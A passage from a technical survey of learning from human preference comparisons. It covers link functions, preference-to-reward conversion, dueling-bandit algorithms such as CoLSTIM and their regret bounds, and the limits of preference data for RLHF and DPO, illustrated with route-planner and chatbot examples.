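Their Lemma 3 concerns noiseless choices, which reveal only a ranking. As with the three emails, a ranking doesn't determine whether a coin toss between the best and worst outcomes is better than the middle one. Utilities of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit the choices perfectly, and so do 1, 0 and −0.5, but the toss has an average utility of −0.25 in the first case and +0.25 in the second.

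People could provide the missing information by comparing gambles instead of outcomes. If someone is indifferent between the middling outcome and a gamble with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst, then the middling outcome's utility lies 60% of the way from the worst to the best. Skalse and colleagues show that noiseless preferences between gambles determine the total utility of each possible course of events, except for the choice of zero point and unit.

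Knox and colleagues suggest that people might judge the decision rather than its outcome. In their example, a coin toss either wins a prize or loses 10, and the alternative is a safe 0. Someone who looks only at outcomes prefers winning to safety and safety to losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. Someone who judges decisions approves of the toss when the prize is 11, even if it loses, and disapproves when the prize is 9. Such judgements reveal the best policy even without noise, but they require people to know which decision was right.

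Lemma 2 concerns an unknown link. Suppose the best outcome beats the middling one 70% of the time, the middling one beats the worst 80% of the time, and the best beats the worst 90.3% of the time. Two models fit all three figures:

| | Best | Middling | Worst | Take the gamble if the chance of the best outcome exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic link | 0.847 | 0 | −1.386 | 62% |
| Link made of straight lines | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 | 60% |

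The second link rises steadily up to a gap of 0.3 and about half as fast after that. If the gamble has a 61% chance of the best outcome, the learner should refuse it under the first model and take it under the second. (The printed proof has the gamble's two probabilities the wrong way round, and with those numbers both models would refuse.)

In this example, the models lead to different choices only when the gamble's chance of the best outcome is between 60% and 62%, and a wrong choice loses little reward. The range can be much wider. Suppose the best outcome beats the middling one 73% of the time, and the middling one beats the worst 99% of the time. Under the logistic link, the gamble is worth taking if the chance of the best outcome is above 82%. If win rates instead rise in proportion to the gap until they reach 100%, the threshold is 68%. Comparing the best outcome with the worst could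 distinguish these links, but their predicted win rates are 99.6% and 100%. Even if the logistic link is correct, it would take about 800 comparisons to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one upset.

Even less of the reward can be recovered if the link varies from pair to pair. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that if people may pay more attention to some pairs than others, any utilities that put each pair in the right order can reproduce the win rates.

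A learner can still improve without knowing the link if people compare batches of results. In Zhang and Ying's *Sign-SZPO* (2025), the learner makes a small random change to its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. Judges then compare batches of results from the old and new policies, each time picking the batch with the higher average utility. If the new policy wins most of these comparisons, the learner moves in the direction of the change, and otherwise it moves the opposite way. This gets around Lemma 2 because the average utility of a large batch is close to the policy's expected utility, and the learner only needs to know which average is higher.

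Zhang and Ying prove that the method approaches a policy that no small change would noticeably improve, though it need not be the best policy overall. The remaining error shrinks as the batches grow, but they concede that people may be unable to average over large batches. They also tested the method on simulated robots, with simulated judges who saw only one result from each policy. On one task, a similar method that inverts the logistic link scored 1,734 when the judges used that link and 1,346 when they used a linear one. The new method scored 1,589 and 1,542 in the same two cases, so ignoring the size of the gap lowered the score a little when the logistic link was right but raised it when that link was wrong.

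### A preference-to-reward interface

If the link is known and choices are noisy, a learner can convert comparisons into rewards while it trains. Wang and colleagues do this with a preference-to-reward interface between the judges and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The algorithm produces trajectories, each a record of the situations and actions in one attempt at a task, and gets their rewards from the interface.

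1. At the start, the interface runs a random policy once and keeps the result, τ₀, as a fixed reference. It also holds a set of candidate utility functions.
2. When the algorithm asks about a trajectory τ, the interface computes the gap u(τ) − u(τ₀) under every remaining candidate.
3. If all these gaps lie within a small tolerance of one another, the interface returns one of them as the reward, and nobody has to compare anything.
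4. If they don't, people compare τ with τ₀ many times. The interface inverts the link at the observed win rate and returns the resulting gap.
5. The interface then discards the candidates that fit the measured gaps badly, judged by the sum of squared errors.

The fixed reference takes care of the missing zero, since every reward is a gap from the same trajectory.

Suppose a route planner for the cyclist uses this interface with a tolerance of 0.2. The cyclist cares only about kilometres of canal path, each worth between 0 and 2 units, and the reference route has none. The first new route has one kilometre, so the reward gap between the two routes could be anywhere from 0 to 2, and the planner has to request comparisons. If the new route wins 73% of 2,000 comparisons, the gap is 0.99, give or take 0.1, and the planner keeps only candidate values between about 0.9 and 1.1 per kilometre. For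 a route with half a kilometre, the rewards under the remaining candidates differ by only 0.1, so the planner supplies a reward without new comparisons. For a route with three kilometres, they differ by 0.6, so the planner requests more.

No cyclist would give 2,000 independent answers to the same question. Wang and colleagues similarly question whether one person could independently rank many copies of the same two items. A developer could ask many people instead, but would then have to assume that they all have the same utilities.

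Their Theorem 4 guarantees that the interface works under three assumptions:

- The set of candidates contains the true utility function.
- The link F is known, F(0) = ½, and its slope is at least some α > 0 for every gap between −H and H, where H is the largest possible gap.
- The reinforcement learning algorithm still works if its rewards are wrong by up to g(ε), where ε is the acceptable shortfall of the final policy.

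If the algorithm needs C attempts at the task to get within ε of the best policy when it observes true rewards, it also needs only C attempts with the interface. The number of comparisons is at most of the order of

d² / (α² g(ε)²),

ignoring logarithmic factors. If the original algorithm fails with probability at most δ, the combination fails with probability at most 2δ. Here d is the eluder dimension, which measures how many mistakes a learner might make, in the worst case, before it identifies the true function. For a weighted sum of features, d is roughly the number of features. It appears squared because about d trajectories trigger questions, and the number of comparisons for each is also proportional to d.

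The interface has advantages over two simpler methods. Asking people about every trajectory would halt training at each step, and the work would grow with the length of training. Learning the whole utility function in advance requires examples of every kind of behaviour that might matter, and collecting those can be as hard as the original task.

Wang and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences may be no harder than learning from rewards. This is true of the number of attempts at the task, but learning from preferences also requires comparisons, which can outnumber the attempts. For a task with S situations, A actions and H steps, where people compare single steps, their bounds are H³SA/ε² attempts and H²S²A²/(α²ε²) comparisons. With 100 situations, 4 actions, 10 steps and α = 0.2, the bound on comparisons is 1,000 times the bound on attempts. Both are worst-case bounds that leave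 out constants and logarithms, so the ratio is only a rough guide. Wang and colleagues also have results for preferences that no utilities can explain.

The slope α matters even more when people compare whole trajectories. For the logistic link, *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) gives 1/α = 2 + e^H + e^(−H), where H is the largest reward gap. The factor 1/α² in the theorem is then about 26 when H is 1, about 23,000 when H is 5, and about 485 million when H is 10. Wang and colleagues suspect that a better analysis could avoid this growth. The standard-error formula gives their view some support, since it implies that the number of comparisons needed to measure a single large gap grows with 1/α rather than 1/α².

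The fixed reference adds to the difficulty because, as the learner improves, its trajectories beat a random one almost every time, and such lopsided comparisons give a poor estimate of the gap between them. Wu and Sun instead compare each new trajectory with one from the previous round's policy. Their learner also requests a comparison only when it is uncertain about the pair. It measures this uncertainty by randomly drawing utility functions that are plausible given the data and checking how much they differ on the pair.

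### Treating a win as a reward

A learner that only needs to find the best option can avoid estimating utilities. In *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (2018, first appeared in 2014), Ailon, Karnin and Joachims feed the result of each duel to an ordinary bandit algorithm as if it were a reward, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that the link is linear. If the left option has average utility μ′ and the right option has average utility μ, the right option wins with probability

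(1 + μ − μ′) / 2.

As long as the left side doesn't change, the right option's win rate increases linearly with its utility. The option with the highest utility therefore wins most often, and the bandit algorithm works with win-rate gaps that are exactly half the utility gaps.

The link's linearity matters because an option's utility may vary from round to round. Suppose one option always has utility 0.5, while another has utility 1 in 40% of rounds and 0.3 in the rest, for an average of 0.58. The second option is better on average, and under the linear link it wins 54% of the time. If people always picked whichever option was better in that round, it would win only 40% of the time, and the learner would settle on the wrong option.

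Regret here is how far the average utility of the two options in each duel falls short of the best option's utility. Under the linear link, this is exactly twice the regret based on winning margins. A win means little if the opponent (the left option) keeps changing, and keeping it steady is difficult. Ailon and colleagues propose three methods.

Doubler runs in phases, each twice as long as the last, starting with 2 rounds. The bandit algorithm restarts at the beginning of each phase and picks the right-hand option in every round, while the left-hand option is drawn at random from the right-hand picks of the previous phase. The left-hand options therefore come from a fixed distribution within a phase and tend to improve from one phase to the next. If the bandit algorithm's regret over T rounds grows like log T, Doubler's grows at most like (log T)². If it grows like a power of T, such as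 √T, Doubler's regret is larger by only a constant factor. Doubler works even with infinitely many options.

MultiSBM is for a finite list of K options. It runs a separate copy of the bandit algorithm for each possible left option, so each copy always compares against the same option. The right option in one round becomes the left option in the next. As the copies learn to pick the best option, it appears on the left more and more often, and a single copy ends up handling most rounds. This keeps the total regret from growing to K times that of a single copy. Over a long enough run, the regret is on the order of log T · Σ 1/Δ_i, where Δ_i is the gap between the best option and option i. This is the same order as for a standard bandit algorithm that observes real rewards. The proof also covers some nonlinear links, provided that each option's utility is constant.

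Sparring runs two copies of a bandit algorithm, one for each side, and gives a reward of 1 to the winner and 0 to the loser. Each copy faces an opponent that is also learning, and Ailon and colleagues could only conjecture that the regret stays low. They compared all three methods with two earlier algorithms in 16 simulated scenarios, each with six options and up to 32,000 rounds. Sparring had the lowest regret in every scenario, including those with a logistic link.

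Ailon and colleagues also point out that, conversely, any dueling-bandit algorithm can be used to solve an ordinary bandit problem with at most twice the regret, so dueling can't be much easier than learning from rewards. Together with the guarantee for MultiSBM, this means that under a linear link, finding the best of a finite list from comparisons incurs the same regret as finding it from rewards, up to a constant factor.

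## How well can a learner do when the contextual model holds?

If the contextual model holds, comparisons can replace rewards with little added regret. A good learner's total regret grows roughly like the square root of the number of rounds T, whether it observes rewards or only the winners of duels. Its average regret per round therefore falls like 1/√T, halving when the number of rounds quadruples. The options may change every round, so the learner can't keep a separate record for each one, as it would in MultiSBM. Bengs and colleagues instead have the learner estimate the weights θ and apply them to options that nobody has compared before.

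### The protocol and two kinds of regret

Suppose a route planner suggests two routes to the cyclist every morning, and the cyclist picks the nicer one. Roadworks and weather change what is available. Each round then has three steps:

1. The learner observes d features for each of n options.
2. It picks two options, i and j, which may be the same.
3. It observes the winner. Option i wins with probability F(θ·(x_i − x_j)). The learner knows F but not θ.

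The best option is the one with the highest utility that day, u*. Bengs and colleagues measure two kinds of regret:

average regret = u* − (u_i + u_j)/2

weak regret = u* − max(u_i, u_j)

Weak regret is zero if either of the two options is the best, while average regret is zero only if both are. *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (Hilgendorf, 2018) suggests using average regret when a bad option spoils the experience, as in a list of search results, and weak regret when only the better option matters. The cyclist rides only one route, so weak regret fits. Average regret is never smaller than weak regret, so any upper limit on average regret also applies to weak regret.

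Both are measured in hidden utility, whereas the usual dueling-bandit regret is measured in winning probability. The choice matters little when utilities are close together. *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Contextual Preference Bandits* (Saha, 2021) shows that if utilities lie between 0 and 1 and the link is logistic, the regret in winning probability is between about one eleventh and one half of the average regret in utility.

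Saha also explains why a standard bandit algorithm fails here. If it treated each pair as a single action and a win for the first option as the reward, it would learn to pit the best option against the worst, since that pair produces the most wins. A dueling learner must instead learn to pair the best option with itself.

### How CoLSTIM picks two options

CoLSTIM, the algorithm of Bengs and colleagues, estimates θ by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the observed results most probable. For the common links this amounts to solving

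Σ (Y_s − F(θ·z_s)) z_s = 0,

where the sum runs over past duels, z_s is the difference between the two options' features, and Y_s is 1 if the first option won and 0 otherwise. At the solution, predicted and actual wins balance in every feature. If there is one feature and every duel has a difference of 1, the solution is the θ for which F(θ) equals the win rate.

The learner also has to track how uncertain its estimate of the weights is. It keeps a d-by-d matrix M, the sum of z_s z_sᵀ over past duels, which grows in the directions the learner has compared most. The width of a feature vector x is √(xᵀM⁻¹x), and a large width means the estimate is uncertain for that combination of features.

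After an initial phase of random duels, each round goes as follows:

1. The learner computes every option's estimated utility and width.
2. It draws noise from the distribution that it assumes people's perceptions follow, such as the Gumbel distribution for Bradley–Terry. A biased coin decides whether each option gets its own draw or all options share one. The learner clips extreme draws.
3. It multiplies the noise by each option's width and adds the result to the estimated utility. The option with the highest total becomes the favourite.
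4. For every option, it computes the estimated lead over the favourite plus a constant c₁ times the width of the difference in features. The option with the highest total becomes the challenger.
5. The two options duel, and the learner updates M and the estimate of θ.

Suppose the planner scores each route from 0 to 1 for waterside and for shade, and estimates their weights as 0.8 and 0.4. M is diagonal, with entries of 100 for waterside and 25 for shade, so the shade weight is less certain. Let c₁ be 2, and suppose the coin flip gives each route its own noise.

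| Route | Waterside, shade | Estimated utility | Width | Noise | Perturbed utility | Optimistic lead over the park |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canal | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.089 | −0.3 | 0.69 | 0.04 + 2 × 0.063 = 0.17 |
| Park | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.117 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Woods | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.180 | 0.5 | 0.53 | −0.24 + 2 × 0.094 = −0.05 |

The park has the highest perturbed utility, so it becomes the favourite. The canal has the best optimistic chance of beating it, so it becomes the challenger. The planner knows least about the woods, but even an optimistic estimate puts that route behind the park. If the optimistic estimate had also put the canal behind the park, the planner would have compared the park with itself.

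Suppose the true weights are 0.7 and 0.5, so the true utilities are 0.66 for the canal, 0.67 for the park and 0.52 for the woods. The duel between park and canal has a weak regret of zero and an average regret of 0.005. A duel between canal and woods would have had a weak regret of 0.01 and an average regret of 0.08.

The noise matters less than it seems. If all three routes had shared the draw of 0.9, the canal would have become the favourite and the park its challenger, so the learner would still have compared the same two routes. Bengs and colleagues note that their guarantees hold even if the learner clips the noise to almost nothing. The favourite is then the option with the highest estimate, and the learner explores through its choice of challenger. The theory also requires knowing only the link F, not the noise behind it.

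### What the theorems guarantee

By Theorem 3.2, CoLSTIM's expected average regret over T rounds is O(d√T log T) if the true weight vector has length at most 1 and two further assumptions hold.

Assumption A1 requires that every feature vector have length at most 1 and that the options available in each round cover all d directions of feature space. The proof relies on this coverage in the initial phase, where random duels must provide some information about every weight so that the estimate of θ starts out close to the true value.

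As stated, A1 is slightly too weak for this. Suppose there are three options and three features, and each feature marks a different option. The options cover all three directions, but adding the same constant to all three weights doesn't affect the duels, so no number of duels can determine the weights. The differences between options have to cover all directions, as Saha states the condition.

Assumption A2 is about the link. Its slope must change smoothly and stay above some μ > 0 for all the gaps that could arise if the weights were near the true ones. The proof uses μ to turn errors in predicted win rates into errors in utility, as in the interface of Wang and colleagues. It appears in the constant

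c₁ = √(d log(T/d) + 2 log T) / (2μ),

so a flat link means wide confidence intervals and a large regret.

The proof shows that, apart from a few exceptional rounds, CoLSTIM incurs a large regret only when it learns something from the comparison. Outside those rounds, the average regret is at most a constant times c₁ times the width of the compared pair. Every comparison shrinks the widths in its direction, and the widths of the compared pairs over T rounds add up to at most √(2dT log(2T/d)). Multiplying this by c₁, which grows like √d, gives the d√T in the theorem. The exceptional rounds include those in which the options get separate noise. The proof assumes the largest possible regret in each of them and relies on their becoming rarer over time, so it doesn't show that imitating people's noise is useful.

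The guarantee is also meaningful only for long runs. The theorem requires an initial phase of random duels that lasts at least d² log(T)/μ² rounds. With 10 features, a logistic link and weights of length 1, μ is about 0.018, and this phase would fill the entire run unless T exceeded roughly 5 million. In their simulations, Bengs and colleagues instead use d × n = 500 random duels.

Corollary 3.3 improves the bound to O(√(dT) log T) under the extra condition that the sum of 1/√λ_t over the rounds is at most c√T for some constant c. Here λ_t is the smallest eigenvalue of M in round t, which measures how much the learner knows about the least explored direction. The paper's abstract gives the √(dT) rate without mentioning this condition.

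The improvement disappears on closer inspection, because c can't be independent of d. Two vectors of length at most 1 differ by at most 2, so each duel adds at most 4 to the sum of M's eigenvalues. After t duels, the smallest of the d eigenvalues is at most 4t/d. In a long run the sum of 1/√λ_t is therefore at least about √d·√T, so c is at least about √d. Substituting this into the bound gives d√T log T again. (The proof also reuses a coin whose cost is already of order d√T log T, but a less frequent use of separate noise would solve that.)

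A second algorithm, Sup-CoLSTIM, achieves the better rate without the eigenvalue condition. It sorts its duels into stages and estimates θ separately in each stage:

- If the stage still contains a pair whose width, multiplied by c₁, exceeds 2^(−s) in stage s, the learner compares such a pair.
- If it doesn't, the learner drops every option whose estimated utility is more than 2^(−s) behind the leader's and moves to the next stage.
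- Once all widths, multiplied by c₁, are below 1/√T, the learner picks a pair by CoLSTIM's rule.

Keeping the stages separate makes the results within a stage statistically independent, which allows narrower confidence intervals. The regret is O(√(dT log n) · (log T)^(3/2)), where n is the number of options per round. Ignoring logarithmic factors, replacing d with √d reduces the bound by a factor of about 3 with 10 features and about 32 with 1,000 features.

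### How much better could a learner do?

Bengs and colleagues also prove that every algorithm has a weak regret of order at least √(dT) on some problem in which feature vectors have length at most 1. If each feature can separately be as large as 1, the lower bound rises to order d√T. In the worst case, weak regret grows as fast as average regret, even though it is the more lenient measure.

Their proof of the larger bound uses weights of either +1/√T or −1/√T. Each comparison then gives so little information about a weight's sign that T comparisons can't determine it reliably. For each of the d weights, there is a fixed chance that the learner gets the sign wrong in at least half the rounds, and each mistake adds regret on the order of 1/√T. Adding this regret over all weights and rounds gives a constant multiple of d√T. The constant in the proof is less than one millionth, so the result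 shows how regret grows but not how large it is.

This worst case depends on utility gaps that shrink as T grows. In a fixed problem, weak regret can be much lower. Hilgendorf describes a 2017 result by Chen and Frazier, who assume a fixed list of options with a Condorcet winner and bound the expected weak regret by a constant that doesn't grow with T.

Saha had already proved a lower bound of order √(dT) for average regret by showing that a dueling algorithm can solve an ordinary bandit problem with linear rewards. For each duel the algorithm selects, one tries both options and reports which gave the larger reward. If the rewards have Gumbel noise, these reports follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. A dueling algorithm with regret of lower order would therefore violate the known lower bound for learning from rewards.

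Saha's own algorithms assume the logistic link and options drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Maximum-Informative-Pair (MaxInP) keeps every option that might still be the best and compares the pair whose difference is most uncertain. Its regret is of order d√T, up to logarithms. Stagewise-Adaptive-Duel uses stages like those of Sup-CoLSTIM and reaches √(dT log n), up to logarithms of T. Saha also lets the learner present more than two options and observe the winner, but this doesn't improve the worst-case rate, no matter how many options the learner presents.

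The two rates match when there are 2^d options per round, because log n is then proportional to d and √(dT log n) becomes d√T. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) cites a lower bound of order d√T for linear utilities when the set of options can be infinite. CoLSTIM's rate is therefore close to the best possible when there are very many options, while the staged algorithms do better when there are few.

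### Simulations

Bengs and colleagues tested CoLSTIM with 50 options and 10 features, and averaged the regret over 100 runs. They drew new feature vectors in every round and varied the length of the weight vector to create easy, medium and hard problems. In the hard problems, the weight vector was longer than the theorem allows. They compared CoLSTIM with MaxInP, random choice, and two algorithms that ignore features (Double Thompson Sampling and Self-Sparring).

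CoLSTIM had the lowest regret in all three kinds of problem, with both Gumbel and Gaussian noise. The algorithms that ignore features performed about the same as random choice, as expected when the options change every round. MaxInP was only slightly better than random.

In Saha's experiments, also with 50 options and 10 features, MaxInP clearly beat its baselines. The two results aren't directly comparable. Saha didn't report the settings for MaxInP, so Bengs and colleagues chose their own, and they replaced its full maximum-likelihood step with an update that takes less computation. CoLSTIM's lead over MaxInP may therefore be partly due to the settings. Bengs and colleagues also left out the staged algorithms because these tend to do poorly in simulations, but in Saha's tests Stagewise-Adaptive-Duel did well and overtook MaxInP as the number of features grew.

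CoLSTIM took about 7 seconds per run to pick options, compared with about 160 for MaxInP, because MaxInP has to examine pairs of options while CoLSTIM makes two passes through the list. These times exclude estimating θ. With full maximum likelihood estimation included, the totals were 747 seconds for CoLSTIM and 910 for MaxInP, a much smaller relative difference. Updating the weights using only the latest duel keeps CoLSTIM's total at about 7 seconds with little effect on regret, but the theorems don't cover this update.

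In two further tests, CoLSTIM assumed the wrong noise distribution. In the first, the true noise was Gumbel but CoLSTIM assumed Gaussian noise, and the results barely changed. In the second, the true noise was Gaussian with variance 5 but CoLSTIM assumed variance 1. Its regret was slightly higher and more variable, but still lower than that of the other algorithms.

These tests were mild, because Gumbel and Gaussian noise give similar link functions unless one option is much better than the other, and getting the variance wrong only changes the unit of utility. Dividing all utilities by √5 makes the assumed model fit exactly. In both tests a shared utility determined the best option, so neither one tested preferences that form cycles.

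### Later algorithms

Subsequent work has mostly kept the shared utility and relaxed other parts of the setting. Di, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, start from the observation that some duels are more predictable than others. The variance of a result is q(1 − q), which is ¼ for an even contest and close to zero for a lopsided one. Their algorithm gives different weights to duels according to how uncertain the learner is about them, and its regret is of order

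d√(Σσ_t²) + d,

up to logarithms, where σ_t² is the variance in round t. If every result were certain, only the d would remain.

The variance can't stay low under LST with a smooth link. A learner with low average regret must eventually compare options of nearly equal utility, and each option in such a duel wins with probability close to 1/2. The total variance then grows like T/4, and the bound returns to d√T. The method can still help early on, when many duels are lopsided.

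A more serious problem is that the link function can be nearly flat. The bounds for CoLSTIM and MaxInP contain a factor κ, the inverse of the link's smallest slope. Under Bradley–Terry with utilities between −5 and 5, κ is over 22,000. *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the underlying problem saturation, meaning that lopsided duels reveal little about the size of the utility gap.

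But a successful learner rarely needs such duels. When it compares two near-best options, the gap is close to zero and the logistic link has its maximum slope of ¼. GINOP, the algorithm of Ben Yahmed and colleagues, takes advantage of this. It picks the pair with the highest sum of estimated utilities plus a bonus for uncertainty about their difference. For linear utilities its regret is of order

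d√T + κd³,

up to logarithms. The factor κ no longer multiplies √T, and the first term matches what a learner achieves with directly observed rewards. On this basis, Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that preferences are as statistically efficient as rewards.

The conclusion applies to very long runs. With 10 features and utilities between −5 and 5, κd³ is about 22 million, and d√T doesn't exceed it until T is over a trillion. With utilities between −1 and 1, hundreds of thousands of rounds are enough. Both figures ignore constants and logarithms. However, GINOP had lower regret than CoLSTIM and MaxInP in simulations with 30 options, 10 features and only 2,000 rounds, so the worst-case term may be pessimistic.

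GINOP and the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues also work when utility isn't a weighted sum of features, provided the learner's set of candidate functions contains the true one. Zhang and colleagues likewise confine the exponential factor to a term that grows only logarithmically with T. But searching a large set of functions can take too much computation, a problem Ben Yahmed and colleagues leave open.

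Neural networks are a practical choice of function, but the theory for them is still far from practice. *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (Oh, Park and Paik, 2025) proves a variance-dependent bound for networks whose width grows like T⁶, where T is the number of rounds. Earlier work needed T¹⁴. Even T⁶ is 10¹⁸ for 1,000 rounds, so the theorem can't explain why the networks in the paper's experiments also did well.

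Other work deals with imperfect feedback:

- *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2026) drops the assumption that the learner receives each result before the next round, for both linear and neural-network utilities.
- *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (2026) adds results that an adversary has corrupted, and features that the learner observes only after choosing.
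- *Replicable Dueling Bandits* (2026) modifies MaxInP so that separate runs tend to make the same choices, by rounding the estimated weights to a random grid that the runs share.

All three still assume that every option has a utility. By contrast, *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability* (2021) models the table of winning probabilities directly.

Wu and Sun study tasks with several steps, where people compare whole trajectories. They assume that both the rewards and the way the state changes are linear in known features. Their algorithm runs in a reasonable time, and its regret grows more slowly than T. Earlier methods with such guarantees were impractical to compute even for tasks with few states and actions.

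### What weaker conditions cost

Without utilities or features, the learner has to learn about each option separately. Yue and co-authors (2012), whose work Hilgendorf describes, assume that a fixed list of K options has a total order and satisfies strong transitivity. They also assume a triangle inequality, meaning that if i is better than j and j is better than k, the margin by which i beats k is at most the sum of the margins by which i beats j and j beats k. Their algorithm, Interleaved Filter, keeps a champion and compares it with all remaining options in turn. It removes any option that clearly loses. If an option clearly beats the champion, it becomes the new champion and the algorithm restarts its estimates.

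When a new champion takes over, a second version, IF2, also removes every option that was behind the old one, even if the evidence was weak. This makes sense under strong transitivity, because an option that loses to the old champion must lose to the new one at least as often. These extra removals lower the regret from order (K log K/ε) log T to order (K/ε) log T, where ε is the margin above 50% by which the best option beats the runner-up. With 50 options and a margin of five percentage points, K/ε is 1,000. Both bounds grow more slowly with T than √T does, but they assume a fixed margin and become useless as ε approaches zero.

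The effect of each transitivity condition is easier to see if the learner only has to find a near-best option, one that no rival beats by more than a margin ε. Ben Yahmed and colleagues mention sorting and tournament methods for such problems, including one by Falahatgar and co-authors (2017). A simple tournament compares the current champion with each of the other n − 1 options once, in a contest of many duels, and replaces the champion only if the challenger is better.

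Under strong transitivity this works because the learner never has to revisit an option it has dropped. Each contest takes on the order of 1/ε² duels, so the total is about n/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. Under moderate transitivity the learner has to measure the margins more carefully, because a new champion that is only slightly better than the old one may do much worse against a third option.

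Under weak transitivity, the number of comparisons a learner needs can grow like n², where n is the number of options. Suppose 100 options have a strict order but nearly every pair is almost even. Each option except the best loses 75% of the time to one better option, chosen at random. To rule out an option, the learner must find the one that clearly beats it among 99 rivals, and to confirm the best option, it must check all 99.

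Producing a full ranking can take this many comparisons even under strong transitivity. Suppose there are 100 options and every pair is almost even, except that the best beats the worst 75% of the time. This table is strongly transitive, but only one of its 4,950 pairs shows a clear preference, and a learner would have to test about half of them on average to find it. Bradley–Terry rules out such a table. Under that model, a 75% win rate requires a utility gap of about 1.1, so any third option must be at least half that gap below the best or above the worst. Either the best beats it at least 63% of the time, or it beats the worst at least that often.

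## Can comparisons settle trade-offs between different situations?

Comparisons alone can't settle trade-offs between different situations. Even if people's preferences are perfectly transitive, a record of which answer they chose for each prompt doesn't show how much one prompt matters compared with another. Noisy choices can supply this information, but only if a given win rate corresponds to the same gain in utility on every prompt.

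Suppose a chatbot receives two prompts equally often. One asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and the better of two answers is worth 10 units more than the worse one. Few people can judge such answers reliably, so the noise in their perceptions has a scale of 10. The other prompt is the student's request for an email to the professor. The better draft is worth only 1 unit more, but the noise scale is 0.5. Dividing each gap by its noise scale and applying the logistic link gives the win rates:

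| Prompt | True gap | Noise scale | Win rate of the better answer | Gap fitted by Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 10 | 10 | 73% | 1 |
| Email | 1 | 0.5 | 88% | 2 |

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which the noise scale is always one. A reward model fitted this way therefore assigns the better email twice the value of the better medical answer, when the email is worth a tenth as much.

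This does no harm if the chatbot can give the better answer to both prompts. But suppose a developer must choose between two versions, each of which gives the better answer to only one prompt. The version with the better medical answer is ahead by an average of 4.5 units per prompt, but its average fitted reward is 0.5 lower than the other version's. More comparisons wouldn't help, because 73% and 88% are the true win rates.

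*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* points out that each prompt can have its own hidden unit of utility, because multiplying the prompt's utilities and noise scale by the same number leaves the choices unchanged. Comparisons can still show the order of the answers to a prompt and the relative sizes of the gaps between them, but not how to convert one prompt's units into another's.

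Preferences are more decisive on some prompts than on others. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) examines a measure that is high when a prompt's answers produce clear preferences. In two collections of chatbot data, it ranged from near zero to its maximum of 0.25. But the measure doesn't show whether a high value comes from large gaps between answers or from low noise.

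### Two prompts are enough for a proof

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can solve this problem from noiseless choices alone. They consider a single developer with preferences over whole models, so the result does not depend on disagreement among people. If these preferences satisfy four standard axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), the developer acts as if maximising the total utility of the model's answers across prompts.

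The proof goes as follows:

1. Two models are available, and they differ on only two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to one prompt, and model 2 gives the better answer to the other.
2. Imagine two developers who agree on which answer to each prompt is better. One cares more about the first prompt and prefers model 1, while the other cares more about the second and prefers model 2.
3. Both developers make the same choice in every comparison of answers to the same prompt, so they produce identical data.
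4. Any algorithm must return the same model for both, which is the wrong model for one of them.

The argument depends on a real conflict between the prompts. Whitfill and Slocum looked for such conflicts during direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss on 100 validation examples fell, but 27% of them ended with a higher loss than they started with. This result is only suggestive evidence of trade-offs, because a higher loss doesn't necessarily mean a worse answer and overfitting could explain some of the cases.

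### Prompts as voters

The two-prompt proof doesn't show how bad the mistake can be. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) use voting theory to work this out in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*. They assume that a language model learns a fixed set of strategies during initial training, such as answering at once or checking every step, and that later training only changes which strategy the model uses for which prompt. This assumption simplifies what happens in a real network, but they cite evidence for it, including the finding that reinforcement learning on a single example can work well.

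Each prompt then acts like a voter who ranks the strategies by the utility of the answers they produce. A model that can't distinguish between prompts has to use one strategy for all of them, just as an electorate has to accept one winner. Here is a version of their example with specific numbers:

| | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility on prompt 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Utility on prompt 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
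| Utility on prompt 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Total utility | 2 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Comparisons won, out of 6 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Strategy C is not the best on any prompt, but it is always close to the best and has the highest total utility. But Strategy A has the highest Borda score and beats C on two of the three prompts. Earlier work showed that standard RLHF amounts to picking the Borda winner in this situation, so RLHF would choose A.

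Counting the wins differently wouldn't solve the problem. If C's utilities were 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, every comparison would have the same result, but C's total would be only 0.5 and A would be the right choice.

### How much utility can a learner lose?

Voting theorists measure this loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable utility and the utility a method obtains from ordinal information. In the example, the ratio is 2.6/2, or 1.3. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that distortion is appealing because a method that can't reach the exact optimum might still guarantee something close to it.

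Such ratios are meaningful only if the utilities have a fixed zero. Adding 1 to every utility in the table would change 2.6/2 to 5.6/5 without making any choice better or worse. Theorists therefore restrict the utilities, often by requiring each prompt's utilities to be non-negative and add up to 1.

Zhao and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.3 that with m strategies, the distortion is at least of order √m. This holds for any starting model and any learning algorithm, even one given the noiseless result of every comparison on every prompt. The theorem applies when there are far more prompts than the model can treat separately.

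The proof is simplest for a model that can't distinguish between prompts at all. Take 100 strategies:

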